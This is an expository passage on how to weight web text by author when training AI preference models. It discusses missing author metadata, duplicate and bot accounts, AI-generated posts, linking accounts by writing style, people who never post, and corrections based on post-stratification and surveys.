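Most web text has no such label by the time developers train on it. FineWeb, for example, is a large collection of English web pages that the AI company Hugging Face prepared from Common Crawl. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) lists nine fields for each document: the text, an ID, the source crawl, the web address, the crawl date, the original file's location, the language, a confidence score for the language, and the number of tokens. There is no field for the author. Hugging Face also masked email and IP addresses, which protects privacy but removes two clues to authorship.

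*EngGPT2* (2026) warns that personal names may still be present in the text of FineWeb-2, a multilingual collection built in a similar way. But a name in a web page may belong to its author, to someone the author quotes, or to someone the page is about. Software that extracts the main text from a page may also remove bylines. In a comparison in *DataComp-LM* (2024), two extraction programs produced documents at most half as long as Common Crawl's own plain-text files, because they trimmed material such as navigation bars and copyright notices. The same trimming could easily remove a username above a comment.

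FineWeb keeps the location of each original file, so a developer could look for an author's name there, but they would be unlikely to find one. Pew Research Center found that only 10% to 15% of the pages in its Common Crawl samples had a publication date in their code, and authors' names may be no more common. Treating each web domain as one author would work for personal blogs, but it would count everyone who posts on the tram forum as the same person.

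Archives of individual sites are much better at recording who wrote what. The Reddit comments that Askell and colleagues used came with aliases, and wikis keep a history of who made each edit. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) describes how that site's public archive records who wrote each answer and who later edited it. Developers can still lose this information when they prepare the text. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) converted Stack Exchange posts and wiki pages to plain text. Anyone who wants to weight text by author has to keep the names during that conversion or calculate the weights beforehand.

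### One person with many accounts

Suppose a prolific poster on the fictional site divides 36 posts among several accounts. The table shows that person's total weight under the methods described earlier.

| Method | One account with 36 posts | Six accounts with 6 posts each | 36 accounts with one post each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume weighting | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Square-root tempering | 6 | 14.7 | 36 |
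| Cap of 5 posts | 5 | 30 | 36 |
| Author weighting | 1 | 6 | 36 |

Equal weight per account therefore rewards splitting more than any other method does. If one prolific supporter of option A uses a separate account for every post, A's share rises from 47.5% to 49.3% (510 of 1,035 accounts). If two do, it reaches 50.9% and A wins. If all 100 prolific posters do, A's share is 65%, the same as when counting posts.

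Splitting one account into several makes no difference to a person's influence only if each account's weight is proportional to its number of posts, which is volume weighting. This is because an account with a + b posts must always weigh as much as two accounts with a and b posts combined. Any method that reduces the influence of prolific posters relative to their output therefore gives them a reason to open more accounts, unless somebody checks that accounts belong to different people.

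Requiring a minimum number of posts per account makes splitting less effective. With a minimum of 10, someone with 36 posts could get at most three accounts counted. But on this site the minimum would also exclude all 900 occasional posters, leaving only the prolific ones, 70% of whom favour A.

Many people open second accounts for innocent reasons, such as to ask about an illness or a divorce, or because they forgot a password. If every prolific poster had two accounts and everyone else had one, A's share would be 49.5%, an error of 2 points. Deliberate splitting can cause a much larger error, and some companies have a motive for it. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that companies promote their products on Reddit to influence AI tools that collect text from the site. A company that knew developers counted each account once would want as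 many accounts as possible.

There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many people on any large site have more than one account. The nearest figure comes from *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. Eight of the profiles had links from more than one Hacker News account, and they identified four additional accounts from evidence such as matching names and employers. That suggests a rate of about 1% among people who had chosen to reveal their identities. People who keep a second account secret would rarely appear in such a sample, so the real rate is probably higher.

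### Organisations, bots and chatbots

Some accounts belong to companies or campaigns. Wojcik and Hughes reviewed each account in their Twitter survey to remove these, which is feasible for a few thousand accounts but not for millions.

Other accounts are partly automated. Among the most prolific tenth of people in the survey, a quarter had at some point let tools post for them. When the researchers instead grouped people by several kinds of activity, including likes and followers, the share was 18% among heavy users and 13% among light users. These figures could include someone whose running app posted a run time once, and they don't show how many tweets were automatic.

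Language models have made this problem much bigger. Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, analysed over a million posts that its browser extension scanned between April and June 2026. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the shares that Pangram classified as entirely AI-generated:

| Platform | Posts of 50 to 250 words | Posts over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
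| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

The percentages are rough because the sample consists of posts that people with an AI detector in their browser happened to see. Humans wrote 98% of the Reddit replies, which is reassuring for anyone who learns preferences from discussions there.

Estimates for the whole web vary more. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and in over a third of the dated pages published since ChatGPT's release. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found AI-generated or AI-edited text in about 24% of pages in August 2026. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same detector, but Visokay and colleagues corrected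 for the detector's mistakes and excluded very short pages, which may explain some of the gap. Language doesn't explain it, since they found more AI text in English than in other languages.

Their estimate was 11.6% for the web's most central sites and 27.5% for the least central, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. A developer would hope to use personal sites to find the views of people who rarely post elsewhere, so this is a problem for efforts to give those people more weight.

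La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, studied who posts machine-generated text. They ran a detector on 9 million long comments posted to 51 subreddits between 2022 and 2024, and counted a comment as machine-generated only if the detector put the probability at 99% or higher. The monthly share of these comments peaked at 8.5% on a subreddit for teenagers and 6.3% on one for science questions, but never exceeded 1.3% on the politics subreddit. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the overall estimate. The figure for the teenagers' subreddit is doubtful, because the detector was already flagging repetitive, unpunctuated comments there before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues attribute those comments to older text generators, but teenagers may have written them.

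About 2% of active users posted all the machine-generated comments, which made up between 10% and 40% of what those users posted. Most of these accounts therefore also contain a real person's writing, and dropping the accounts would discard it.

An account name also doesn't show whose preference a machine-written post expresses. If someone asks a chatbot to polish their argument for the tram, the view is still theirs. If they ask it for a post about local transport and publish the result, the view may be the chatbot's. Author weighting counts both posts as a person's opinion.

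Votes don't filter these comments out, either. La Cava and colleagues compared scores for machine and human comments in 102 combinations of subreddit and month. The difference was statistically significant in 26, and machine comments scored higher in 25 of those. The comparison didn't account for topic or the author's popularity, which could explain some of the difference. But a preference model that learns from Reddit votes may be learning partly from people's reactions to chatbots.

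### Pages with many authors

Wiki pages have the opposite problem, because several people share one text. Suppose three people wrote a 1,000-word article about the tram. Alice made 40 small edits, mostly to punctuation. Bob pasted in a long draft, most of which the others later replaced. Carol rewrote several sections.

| Contributor | Edits | Words added | Words in the current version |
|---|---|---|---|
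| Alice | 40 (87%) | 60 (3%) | 50 (5%) |
| Bob | 1 (2%) | 1,200 (61%) | 300 (30%) |
| Carol | 5 (11%) | 700 (36%) | 650 (65%) |

Each way of measuring contributions to Wikipedia ranks a different person first. The usual figures on how few people write it count edits or new articles, so they may not identify the people who wrote most of the text readers see.

A language model trained on the current article learns from the surviving words, so those are the best basis for weighting the article's authors. Developers could weight each word by 1 divided by the number of surviving words its author has on the whole wiki. Carol's words here would then have little weight if she had written a thousand other articles.

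Surviving words are harder to count than edits. If a vandal deletes the article and Alice restores it, a simple program would credit her with 1,000 new words. Someone who moves a paragraph from one article to another can also get credit for writing it. To avoid such mistakes, software has to compare each version with all earlier ones, not just the one before it.

A sentence may also last for years because everyone agrees with it or because nobody has read the page, so survival doesn't necessarily show approval. The measure also leaves out deletions, although whoever cut 900 words of Bob's draft expressed a clear preference about it. For a preference model trained on Wikipedia reversions, like the one Askell and colleagues built, it makes more sense to weight by whoever made the decision than by whoever wrote the words.

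Shared authorship matters less on Stack Exchange. Liu found that on the median site, other people edited only 6% of answers within 30 days, while authors edited 27% themselves. Crediting an answer to its original author is therefore usually accurate enough.

### Linking accounts by what people write

Researchers have tried to identify accounts that belong to the same person by comparing their posts. Andrews and Bishop (2019), in *Learning Invariant Representations of Social Media Users*, trained a neural network on comments by 120,601 Reddit users. They then tested whether it could match 16 comments that a user wrote in the first half of a month to the same user among 111,396 samples from the second half. The network ranked the right user first 15% of the time using the text alone, and 44% when it also used the subreddit and hour of each comment.

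This is remarkable with so many candidates, but merging each account with its top match would still be wrong more often than right. The subreddit and hour may also help less with real second accounts, which people often create so they can post somewhere else.

Lermen and colleagues did better with language models, which can use both people's style and the facts they reveal about themselves. Their program could also leave a user unmatched. In one test, they split Reddit users' comments into two periods separated by a year. The program correctly matched a third of the users at 99% precision, meaning 99% of the matches it proposed were right. A harder test matched people's comments on the main film subreddit to their comments on smaller film subreddits, using only the films they discussed. The program found 8.5% of these matches at 90% precision. For people who had mentioned at least ten of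 the same films in both places, it found 48%.

In these tests every account had a match to find. On a real site most accounts may have none, and false matches then become a bigger problem. Let π be the share of accounts that have a match. Let T be the share of those that the program links correctly, W the share of those that it links to the wrong account, and F the share of accounts without a match that it links to somebody anyway. Then:

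- precision = πT ÷ (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Suppose 1% of 10,000 accounts have a match. The program links half of these correctly and none to the wrong account, but it also links 1% of the accounts that have no match. It makes 50 correct links and 99 false ones, for a precision of 34%, and each false link merges strangers into one voter. A more cautious program avoids this but misses more duplicates. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

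Linking accounts also works worst where author weighting depends on it most. Andrews and Bishop included only users with at least 100 comments in a month, and Lermen and colleagues found that people who share more are much easier to match. Someone who spreads 36 posts over 36 accounts gives either method almost nothing to compare. They could also use a chatbot to rewrite each post in a different style.

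Matching accounts to people poses a serious privacy risk. In another experiment, an AI agent with web access tried to identify 338 Hacker News users after the researchers had removed their names and links. It identified 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, for $1 to $4 per profile. These people had once linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were easier to identify than most. Still, the same methods could expose whistleblowers, activists or people hiding from an abusive partner, so Lermen and colleagues withheld their code. People also have good reason to keep their accounts separate if they use a second name to discuss migraine without their employer finding out.

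Removing some duplicate votes from an opinion estimate seems far too small a benefit to justify that. A site's owner may be able to find many duplicates from log-in records it already holds, without giving outsiders a list of linked accounts. An analyst without such records can at least report how many duplicates it would take to change the result. On the fictional site, B leads by 525 to 475, so 51 extra accounts for A would put A ahead.

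### Activity limits and AI filters

A cruder remedy is to exclude accounts that post suspiciously often. Andrews and Bishop dropped users with more than 500 comments in a month to reduce the influence of "bots and atypical users", and Lermen and colleagues also excluded very active accounts. This is reasonable in a study of linking, but an estimate of what users prefer should include atypical users, because they are still people.

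Suppose ten bots join the fictional site, each posting 36 times for A. Under author weighting, they raise A's share from 47.5% to 48.0%. Excluding every account with more than 30 posts would remove the bots and all 100 prolific people, and lower the share to 45%, an error five times as large as the one the bots caused. A limit makes more sense if it is too high for any human to reach but low enough to exclude accounts like those on Reddit that posted about four comments a second. But no upper limit catches an operator who runs thousands of accounts that each post once.

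Removing only the posts that look machine-written keeps the rest of each person's writing. But detectors make mistakes, and may make more of them with some people than with others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that an older OpenAI detector, tested on 59,947 Reddit posts, flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by Reddit users in general. The difference is small, and some of the flagged posts may have been AI-generated.

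Even a filter that is equally accurate for everyone would be more likely to exclude people who post rarely. If it wrongly removed 2% of human posts at random, about 18 of the 900 occasional posters would lose their only post and therefore their vote. The 100 prolific posters would typically lose one of their 36 posts each, and their votes would still count in full under author weighting.

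## People who never post

Author weighting can't help with people who have written nothing, because they have no posts to reweight. A Pew poll from just before the 2020 election, cited by the American think tank AEI, found that about 70% of American social media users never or rarely posted about political and social issues.

### What posts can prove about everyone

Suppose 30% of a population posts, and 60% of those who post favour option A. Posters who favour A are then 18% of the population. If none of the silent people agree with them, support for A is 18%. If all of the silent people do, it is 88%. In symbols, if a share p of the population posts and a share y of the posters favours A:

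- lowest possible support = p × y
- highest possible support = p × y + (1 − p)

The distance between these bounds is always 1 − p, the share of people who never post. Collecting more posts from the same people doesn't narrow it, and neither does using more accurate software to read them. Even if all of the 30% who post favoured A, we would know only that support for A is at least 30%. Posts alone can't show that A has a majority unless more than half of the population posts.

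On the tram forum, 230 of the 500 posters favour the tram. Support among all 1,000 members must therefore be between 23% and 73%, and the true figure is 38%. For the town's 20,000 adults, the bounds are about 1% and 99%, so the posts alone give the council almost no information about support across the town.

The bounds also hold only if people post what they think. In *Silence and Noise*, Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) surveyed 390 social media users and interviewed 20 about the difference between their private opinions and the ones they shared. People were less likely to share an opinion if they had a large audience, posted rarely or felt that few others agreed with them. Those who did speak often adjusted what they said towards what they thought was the group's view. If that is common, the 60% is itself uncertain and the true range is even wider.

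The bounds can be narrowed by assuming that support among silent people is within d points of support among posters. Support in the whole population is then within 0.7 × d points of 60%. If d is 10, that range is 53% to 67%. A loses its majority only if silent people are over 14 points less favourable than posters. The gaps in Pew's linked surveys were smaller than that on several social questions, but they were between prolific users and everyone else rather than between posters and people who never post.

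### Do silent people resemble posters like them?

Analysts usually assume that people who never post have the same views, on average, as posters with the same known traits. If 38% of posters aged 40 to 64 favour A, for example, analysts assume that 38% of people in that age group who never post do too.

The assumption fails if people's views affect whether they post, even among people of the same age, sex and education. Two populations could produce identical posts, with 30% of people posting and 60% of posters favouring A, but differ in their overall support for A. If supporters and opponents are equally likely to post, 60% of the population favours A. If 42% of supporters post but only 21% of opponents do, only 43% of the population favours it.

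One reason to expect something like this is the *spiral of silence*, the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory that people who think their opinion is unpopular keep it to themselves, which makes it seem even less popular.

People also choose which topics to post about. Pokhriyal, Valentino and Vosoughi (2023), in *Quantifying participation biases on social media*, estimated who was discussing gun control on Twitter. In a national poll, 86% of Democratic men, 92% of Democratic women, 20% of Republican men and 26% of Republican women thought controlling gun violence was more important than protecting gun rights. The researchers used survey figures like these to find the mix of the four groups that best explained the balance of opinion in the tweets. Twitter's users leaned Democratic and included about as many women as men, but the inferred mix had slightly more Republicans than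 Democrats, and more men than women.

This is a clever way to learn about a group without identifying anyone in it, but it assumes that Democrats who tweet about guns have the same views as Democrats in general, which is the point in question. Suppose half of the people tweeting are Democrats and half are Republicans. If their views match those of their parties, about 56% of them will favour gun control. If they are 10 points less favourable than their parties, the figure will be 46%, and the simplest version of the method would give an estimate of only 35% Democrats.

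Pew Research Center also found that people who tweet about politics are more likely than other users to attend rallies and contact elected officials. An activist may have the same age, sex and degree as a neighbour who never thinks about politics, but matching them on those traits doesn't make their views alike.

### A Reddit experiment that included silent people

Testing the assumption requires data about people who stay silent, which a collection of posts lacks. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) collected this data by recruiting people before anyone knew who would post. They advertised on Reddit, surveyed the Americans who responded, and randomly assigned 520 of them to six private communities. Over four weeks in the summer of 2024, the researchers posted statements on 20 political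 issues, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, and surveyed participants every week, whether or not they had commented.

In all, 331 people wrote 5,819 comments, and the busiest wrote 114. The other 189 wrote nothing. The researchers counted people as lurkers only if they had answered at least one weekly survey, since those who answered none might not have been reading.

None of the demographic traits examined significantly predicted who would lurk, but people's perceptions of the discussions did. Lurkers were more likely to find them toxic and polarised, and less likely to find them respectful, constructive or enjoyable. Demographic corrections, such as weighting by age and gender, would therefore have done little to correct for this difference in opinion between lurkers and posters.

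Among people who did comment, the pattern reversed, and those who saw the discussions as toxic and the group as polarised wrote more comments. Men and people with a strong interest in politics also wrote more. Oswald and colleagues conclude that toxic debate motivates an active minority and deters a largely silent majority. A system that inferred from the comments how much hostility people will tolerate would therefore draw mainly on people who kept commenting despite it.

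The order of events is less certain. Participants described the discussions while they were going on, so people who commented a lot may have noticed more hostility because more of it was aimed at them. Perceptions also varied greatly within the same community, and their correlation with the community's toxicity, as measured by software, was only 0.15. With just six communities, it is hard to tell how much actual toxicity mattered.

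The experiment provides less evidence about whether lurkers held different political opinions. Their opinions didn't change in a noticeably different way from other participants' over the four weeks, but two groups can change in the same way and still disagree. Most participants were also liberals who agreed on many of the issues, which left little room for the groups to differ.

One result contradicts the spiral of silence. Among people who commented, those who thought their views were further from the group's wrote more. If that also happens elsewhere, dissenters will be overrepresented in a count of posts. Author weighting can correct this, because everyone in this group comments and the dissenters just write more.

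Oswald and colleagues also tried to get more people to take part. In two of the communities, they paid participants $2 for each day on which they wrote at least one serious comment, up to $40. This significantly lowered the Gini coefficient for commenting, but the change was modest given how generous the offer was. Two other communities got reminders to stay civil and some automatic filtering, which made no measurable difference to how unequally people commented. Toxicity was already low everywhere (0.11 on average, on a 0 to 1 scale), and the researchers didn't punish anyone for breaking the rules, so stricter moderation might have a larger effect on a more toxic forum.

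People whose comments got more upvotes than downvotes tended to comment more afterwards, which suggests that approval might be a cheaper reward than money. Max Planck Society's *Online discussions*, a press release about the experiment, recommends rewarding people for their first contribution and capping the number of comments per person. A cap would make the busiest people less dominant, but it would reduce silence only if quieter people then started to comment.

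The silent people in this experiment were probably not typical lurkers. They had answered an advertisement, completed a survey and joined a political discussion that they knew researchers were watching. Nearly two thirds of participants commented, far more than on most sites. Posters and lurkers on an ordinary forum could well differ more than they did here.

### What silence does to research

Oswald and Schulz also co-wrote *The Tip of the Iceberg*, the review of research on the gap between producing and consuming political content. *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) summarises its argument that researchers who rely on posts can misjudge both how varied opinions are and which way the majority leans.

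Leaving out people who never post can distort the estimated spread of opinion even when the average is correct. Suppose people rate a policy from −2 to 2. Half of the posters choose −2 and half choose 2, while the silent 70% of the population all choose 0. The average is 0 whether or not the analyst includes the silent people. But the standard deviation is 2 among posters and only 1.1 in the whole population, so the posts make people look almost twice as divided as they are.

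When journalists report such mistaken findings, their stories can distort what people who don't use social media think, and even the positions legislators take, according to the review. A politician who reads that voters are bitterly divided may stop looking for a compromise that most of them would accept.

The review recommends showing users how many people viewed a post as well as how many shared it. View counts would also help analysts, because the bounds depend on p, the share of people who post, and analysts can't calculate p without knowing how many people read but don't post. Baqir (2025), in *Unveiling the drivers of active participation in social media discourse*, used data on passive consumption to measure how common active participation is. But view counts don't show readers' preferences, since someone who reads a post in favour of the tram may agree with it, hate it or have opened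 it by accident.

### Post-stratification

*Post-stratification* reweights groups in a sample to match their known shares of the target population. An analyst who has posts labelled by author can do it in four steps:

1. Average each author's posts, so that prolific posters don't dominate their group.
2. Sort the authors into groups whose share of the population is known, for example from a census.
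3. Calculate the support for A in each group, counting every author once.
4. Multiply each group's support by its share of the population, and add up the results.

The same calculation weights each author by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the posters. The table applies it to a fictional town of 10,000 adults, 3,000 of whom post.

| Age | Share of adults | Share of posters | Posters who favour A | Weight of each poster |
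|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 35% | 70% | 70% | 0.5 |
| 40 to 64 | 40% | 25% | 38% | 1.6 |
| 65 and over | 25% | 5% | 30% | 5 |

Among the posters, 60% favour A. Weighting lowers the estimate to 0.35 × 70 + 0.40 × 38 + 0.25 × 30, or 47.2%, which is no longer a majority. The unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. By Kish's formula, the 3,000 posters are equivalent to about 1,450 equally weighted ones, partly because 150 older posters represent 2,500 people.

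The bounds are still 18% and 88%, because there is no new information about the 7,000 silent people. Post-stratification picks a point between the bounds by assuming that silent people agree with posters of their own age. If silent people of every age are 10 points more favourable to A than posters of that age, true support is 54.2%. The correction would then replace an estimate 6 points too high with one that is 7 points too low and wrongly shows A losing.

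Adding more traits makes the assumption more plausible, but a census may not include counts for each combination of traits. *Raking* avoids the need for these counts by adjusting the weights to match the age totals, then the gender totals, and so on, repeating the cycle until all the totals match. More traits also mean smaller groups. If nobody over 65 posts, calculating that group's weight requires dividing by zero, which is the same problem that author weighting has with people who never post.

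Polling researchers often estimate opinion in small groups with *multilevel regression and post-stratification*, which draws partly on data from similar groups. *PoSSUM* (2025), a protocol for polling social media users with language models, uses this method and lists the choice to use social media and "attention selection" among the likely sources of bias in its samples. Post-stratification weights can remove such bias only if traits like age and gender account for it.

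### Correcting tweets for age, gender, income and education

Opinion pollsters rarely know the right answer, so they can't easily tell whether weighting improves their estimates. Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2021) could check in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, because they predicted county health statistics already available from official records and large surveys. They used tweets by 6.06 million people in 2,041 American counties, from the collection used in the 2018 test of author weighting. Their uncorrected predictions already gave every author equal weight.

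The researchers guessed users' age, gender, income and education from the words in their tweets, then compared each county's users with its census figures. They weighted the users accordingly and used the reweighted language to predict deaths from heart disease, suicides, life satisfaction, and the share of adults in poor or fair health. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual figures. Its last two columns show results after the researchers changed the method.

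| Traits corrected | Standard weights | With adjusted guesses | With adjusted guesses and at least 50 users per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .640 | .640 | .640 |
| Age | .487 | .587 | .624 |
| Gender | .641 | .639 | .639 |
| Income | .599 | .625 | .674 |
| Education | .648 | .648 | .648 |
| All four, by raking | .541 | .588 | .634 |

Standard weights for age, for income and for all four traits together made the predictions worse. One reason is that the software's estimates clustered, because models of this kind produce estimates close to the average of the people in their training data. In a typical county, the estimated median age of Twitter users was 22, while Pew's national surveys implied a median of about 29. The weights therefore corrected for a sample that looked younger than it was.

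The other reason is that some counties had hardly any users in some groups. Suppose a county has 100 Twitter users and only one seems to be over 65, but 20% of the county's adults are over 65. That user gets a weight of 20, so one person's vocabulary makes up a fifth of the county's average. If the software guessed the age wrong, the correction adds a large error.

Giorgi and colleagues made three changes:

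- They stretched the guesses so that the national share of users in each group matched Pew's figures.
- They merged neighbouring groups in each county until every group had a minimum number of users.
- They added k imaginary users to each county, with the same mix of traits as its real population.

With a k of 10, the county in the example gains 10 imaginary users, two of them over 65. Three of its 110 users are then over 65, so the older user's weight falls from 20 to 7.3. A very large k brings every weight close to 1, which leaves almost no correction.

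The researchers' final version used all three changes, with a minimum of 50 users per group and k set to 10. It corrected for income, and also for education when predicting heart disease and general health. The next table shows how much of the variation between counties the predictions explained.

| Statistic | Without correction | With correction | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease deaths | 56.3% | 58.8% | 4% |
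| Suicides | 37.1% | 38.8% | 5% |
| Life satisfaction | 18.7% | 28.6% | 53% |
| Poor or fair health | 55.2% | 60.3% | 9% |

The average relative gain of 17.8% comes mostly from life satisfaction, and the other three statistics average about 6%. The researchers also chose their settings by trying many combinations on these same four statistics, so the gain on a new statistic might be smaller.

These statistics describe whole counties, including people who never tweet, so the improvement is some evidence that demographic weights can make posters' language more representative of people who never post. As evidence about preferences, though, it has the same weaknesses as the 2018 test.

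Twitter users were much younger than the population, but correcting for age alone gave worse predictions than no correction in all three versions in the first table. Matching a sample more closely to the census can therefore make its predictions worse.

### Asking a random sample

The stronger remedy is to ask people directly, including those who never post. Suppose silent people in the fictional town are 10 points more favourable to A than posters of the same age. A random sample of the 7,000 silent people would then show about 51.7% support for A. Combining this with the posters' 60% gives 0.7 × 51.7 + 0.3 × 60, or 54.2%, which is the town's true level of support.

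If 400 silent people answer, the margin of error for the whole town is about 3.4 points. An ordinary survey would need about 800 interviews to do as well, so using the posts halves the number of interviews the council needs. This works only if the posts show what their writers really think, and Wang and colleagues' findings give some reason to doubt that they do.

A safer design samples everyone and uses the answers to calibrate the text-based estimate:

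- calibrated estimate = text-based estimate + average of (survey answer − text-based prediction)

The average covers the people in the survey, whose answers count as 1 for A and 0 for B. The prediction for a poster comes from their posts, and the prediction for a silent person is the share of same-age posters who favour A. In the example, the predictions average 47.2% and the answers average 54.2%, so the correction adds 7 points. If the software had misread the posts, the same step would correct for that too.

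With 400 interviews, adding posts to the survey reduces the margin of error from 5 points to about 4. The gain is fairly small because most people in this town never post, and their age only weakly predicts their opinions.

Calibrating in this way also requires matching survey answers to accounts. In *Combining Survey and Social Media Data*, only about 30% of respondents were willing to share their account information. Opponents of COVID-19 measures were less willing than supporters to share their Facebook accounts. Willingness didn't vary with demographic traits, so demographic weights would not fix the resulting bias. The council could avoid matching accounts by asking respondents whether they had posted about the tram, then comparing the posters' answers as a group with the forum's posts.

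Oswald and colleagues recommend recruiting people for a survey first and collecting their posts afterwards. That way, people who never post are in the data from the beginning. This approach takes more work than downloading an archive, and people drop out. In their experiment, 29% of admitted participants either missed the final survey or answered none of the weekly ones.

The main reason to read posts instead of interviewing people is cost. At $25 per interview, 400 interviews would cost the council $10,000 for a single question. Pokhriyal and colleagues add that surveys are slow and that fewer people now take part in them. People who decline an interview are also silent, so the same bounds apply to them. If only half of those invited answer, the answers alone can narrow the share of all invitees who hold a given view only to a range 50 percentage points wide. Even so, a survey on several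 subjects is less likely than a tram forum to attract mainly people who care about trams.

A calibration also goes out of date, because the mix of people who post can change, as it did on X. The 7-point correction applies to one question at one time. The council could repeat the survey once a year and use posts to follow changes in between.

For a preference model, the survey would ask a random sample of people to choose between pairs of answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the posters' 60% puts A's score 0.41 above B's, and the calibrated 54.2% puts it 0.17 above, so developers could lower the difference by 0.24 for that pair. But no survey can cover the millions of subjects people ask chatbots about. For the other subjects, developers would have to assume the gap between posters and silent people is about the same as on the questions in the survey.
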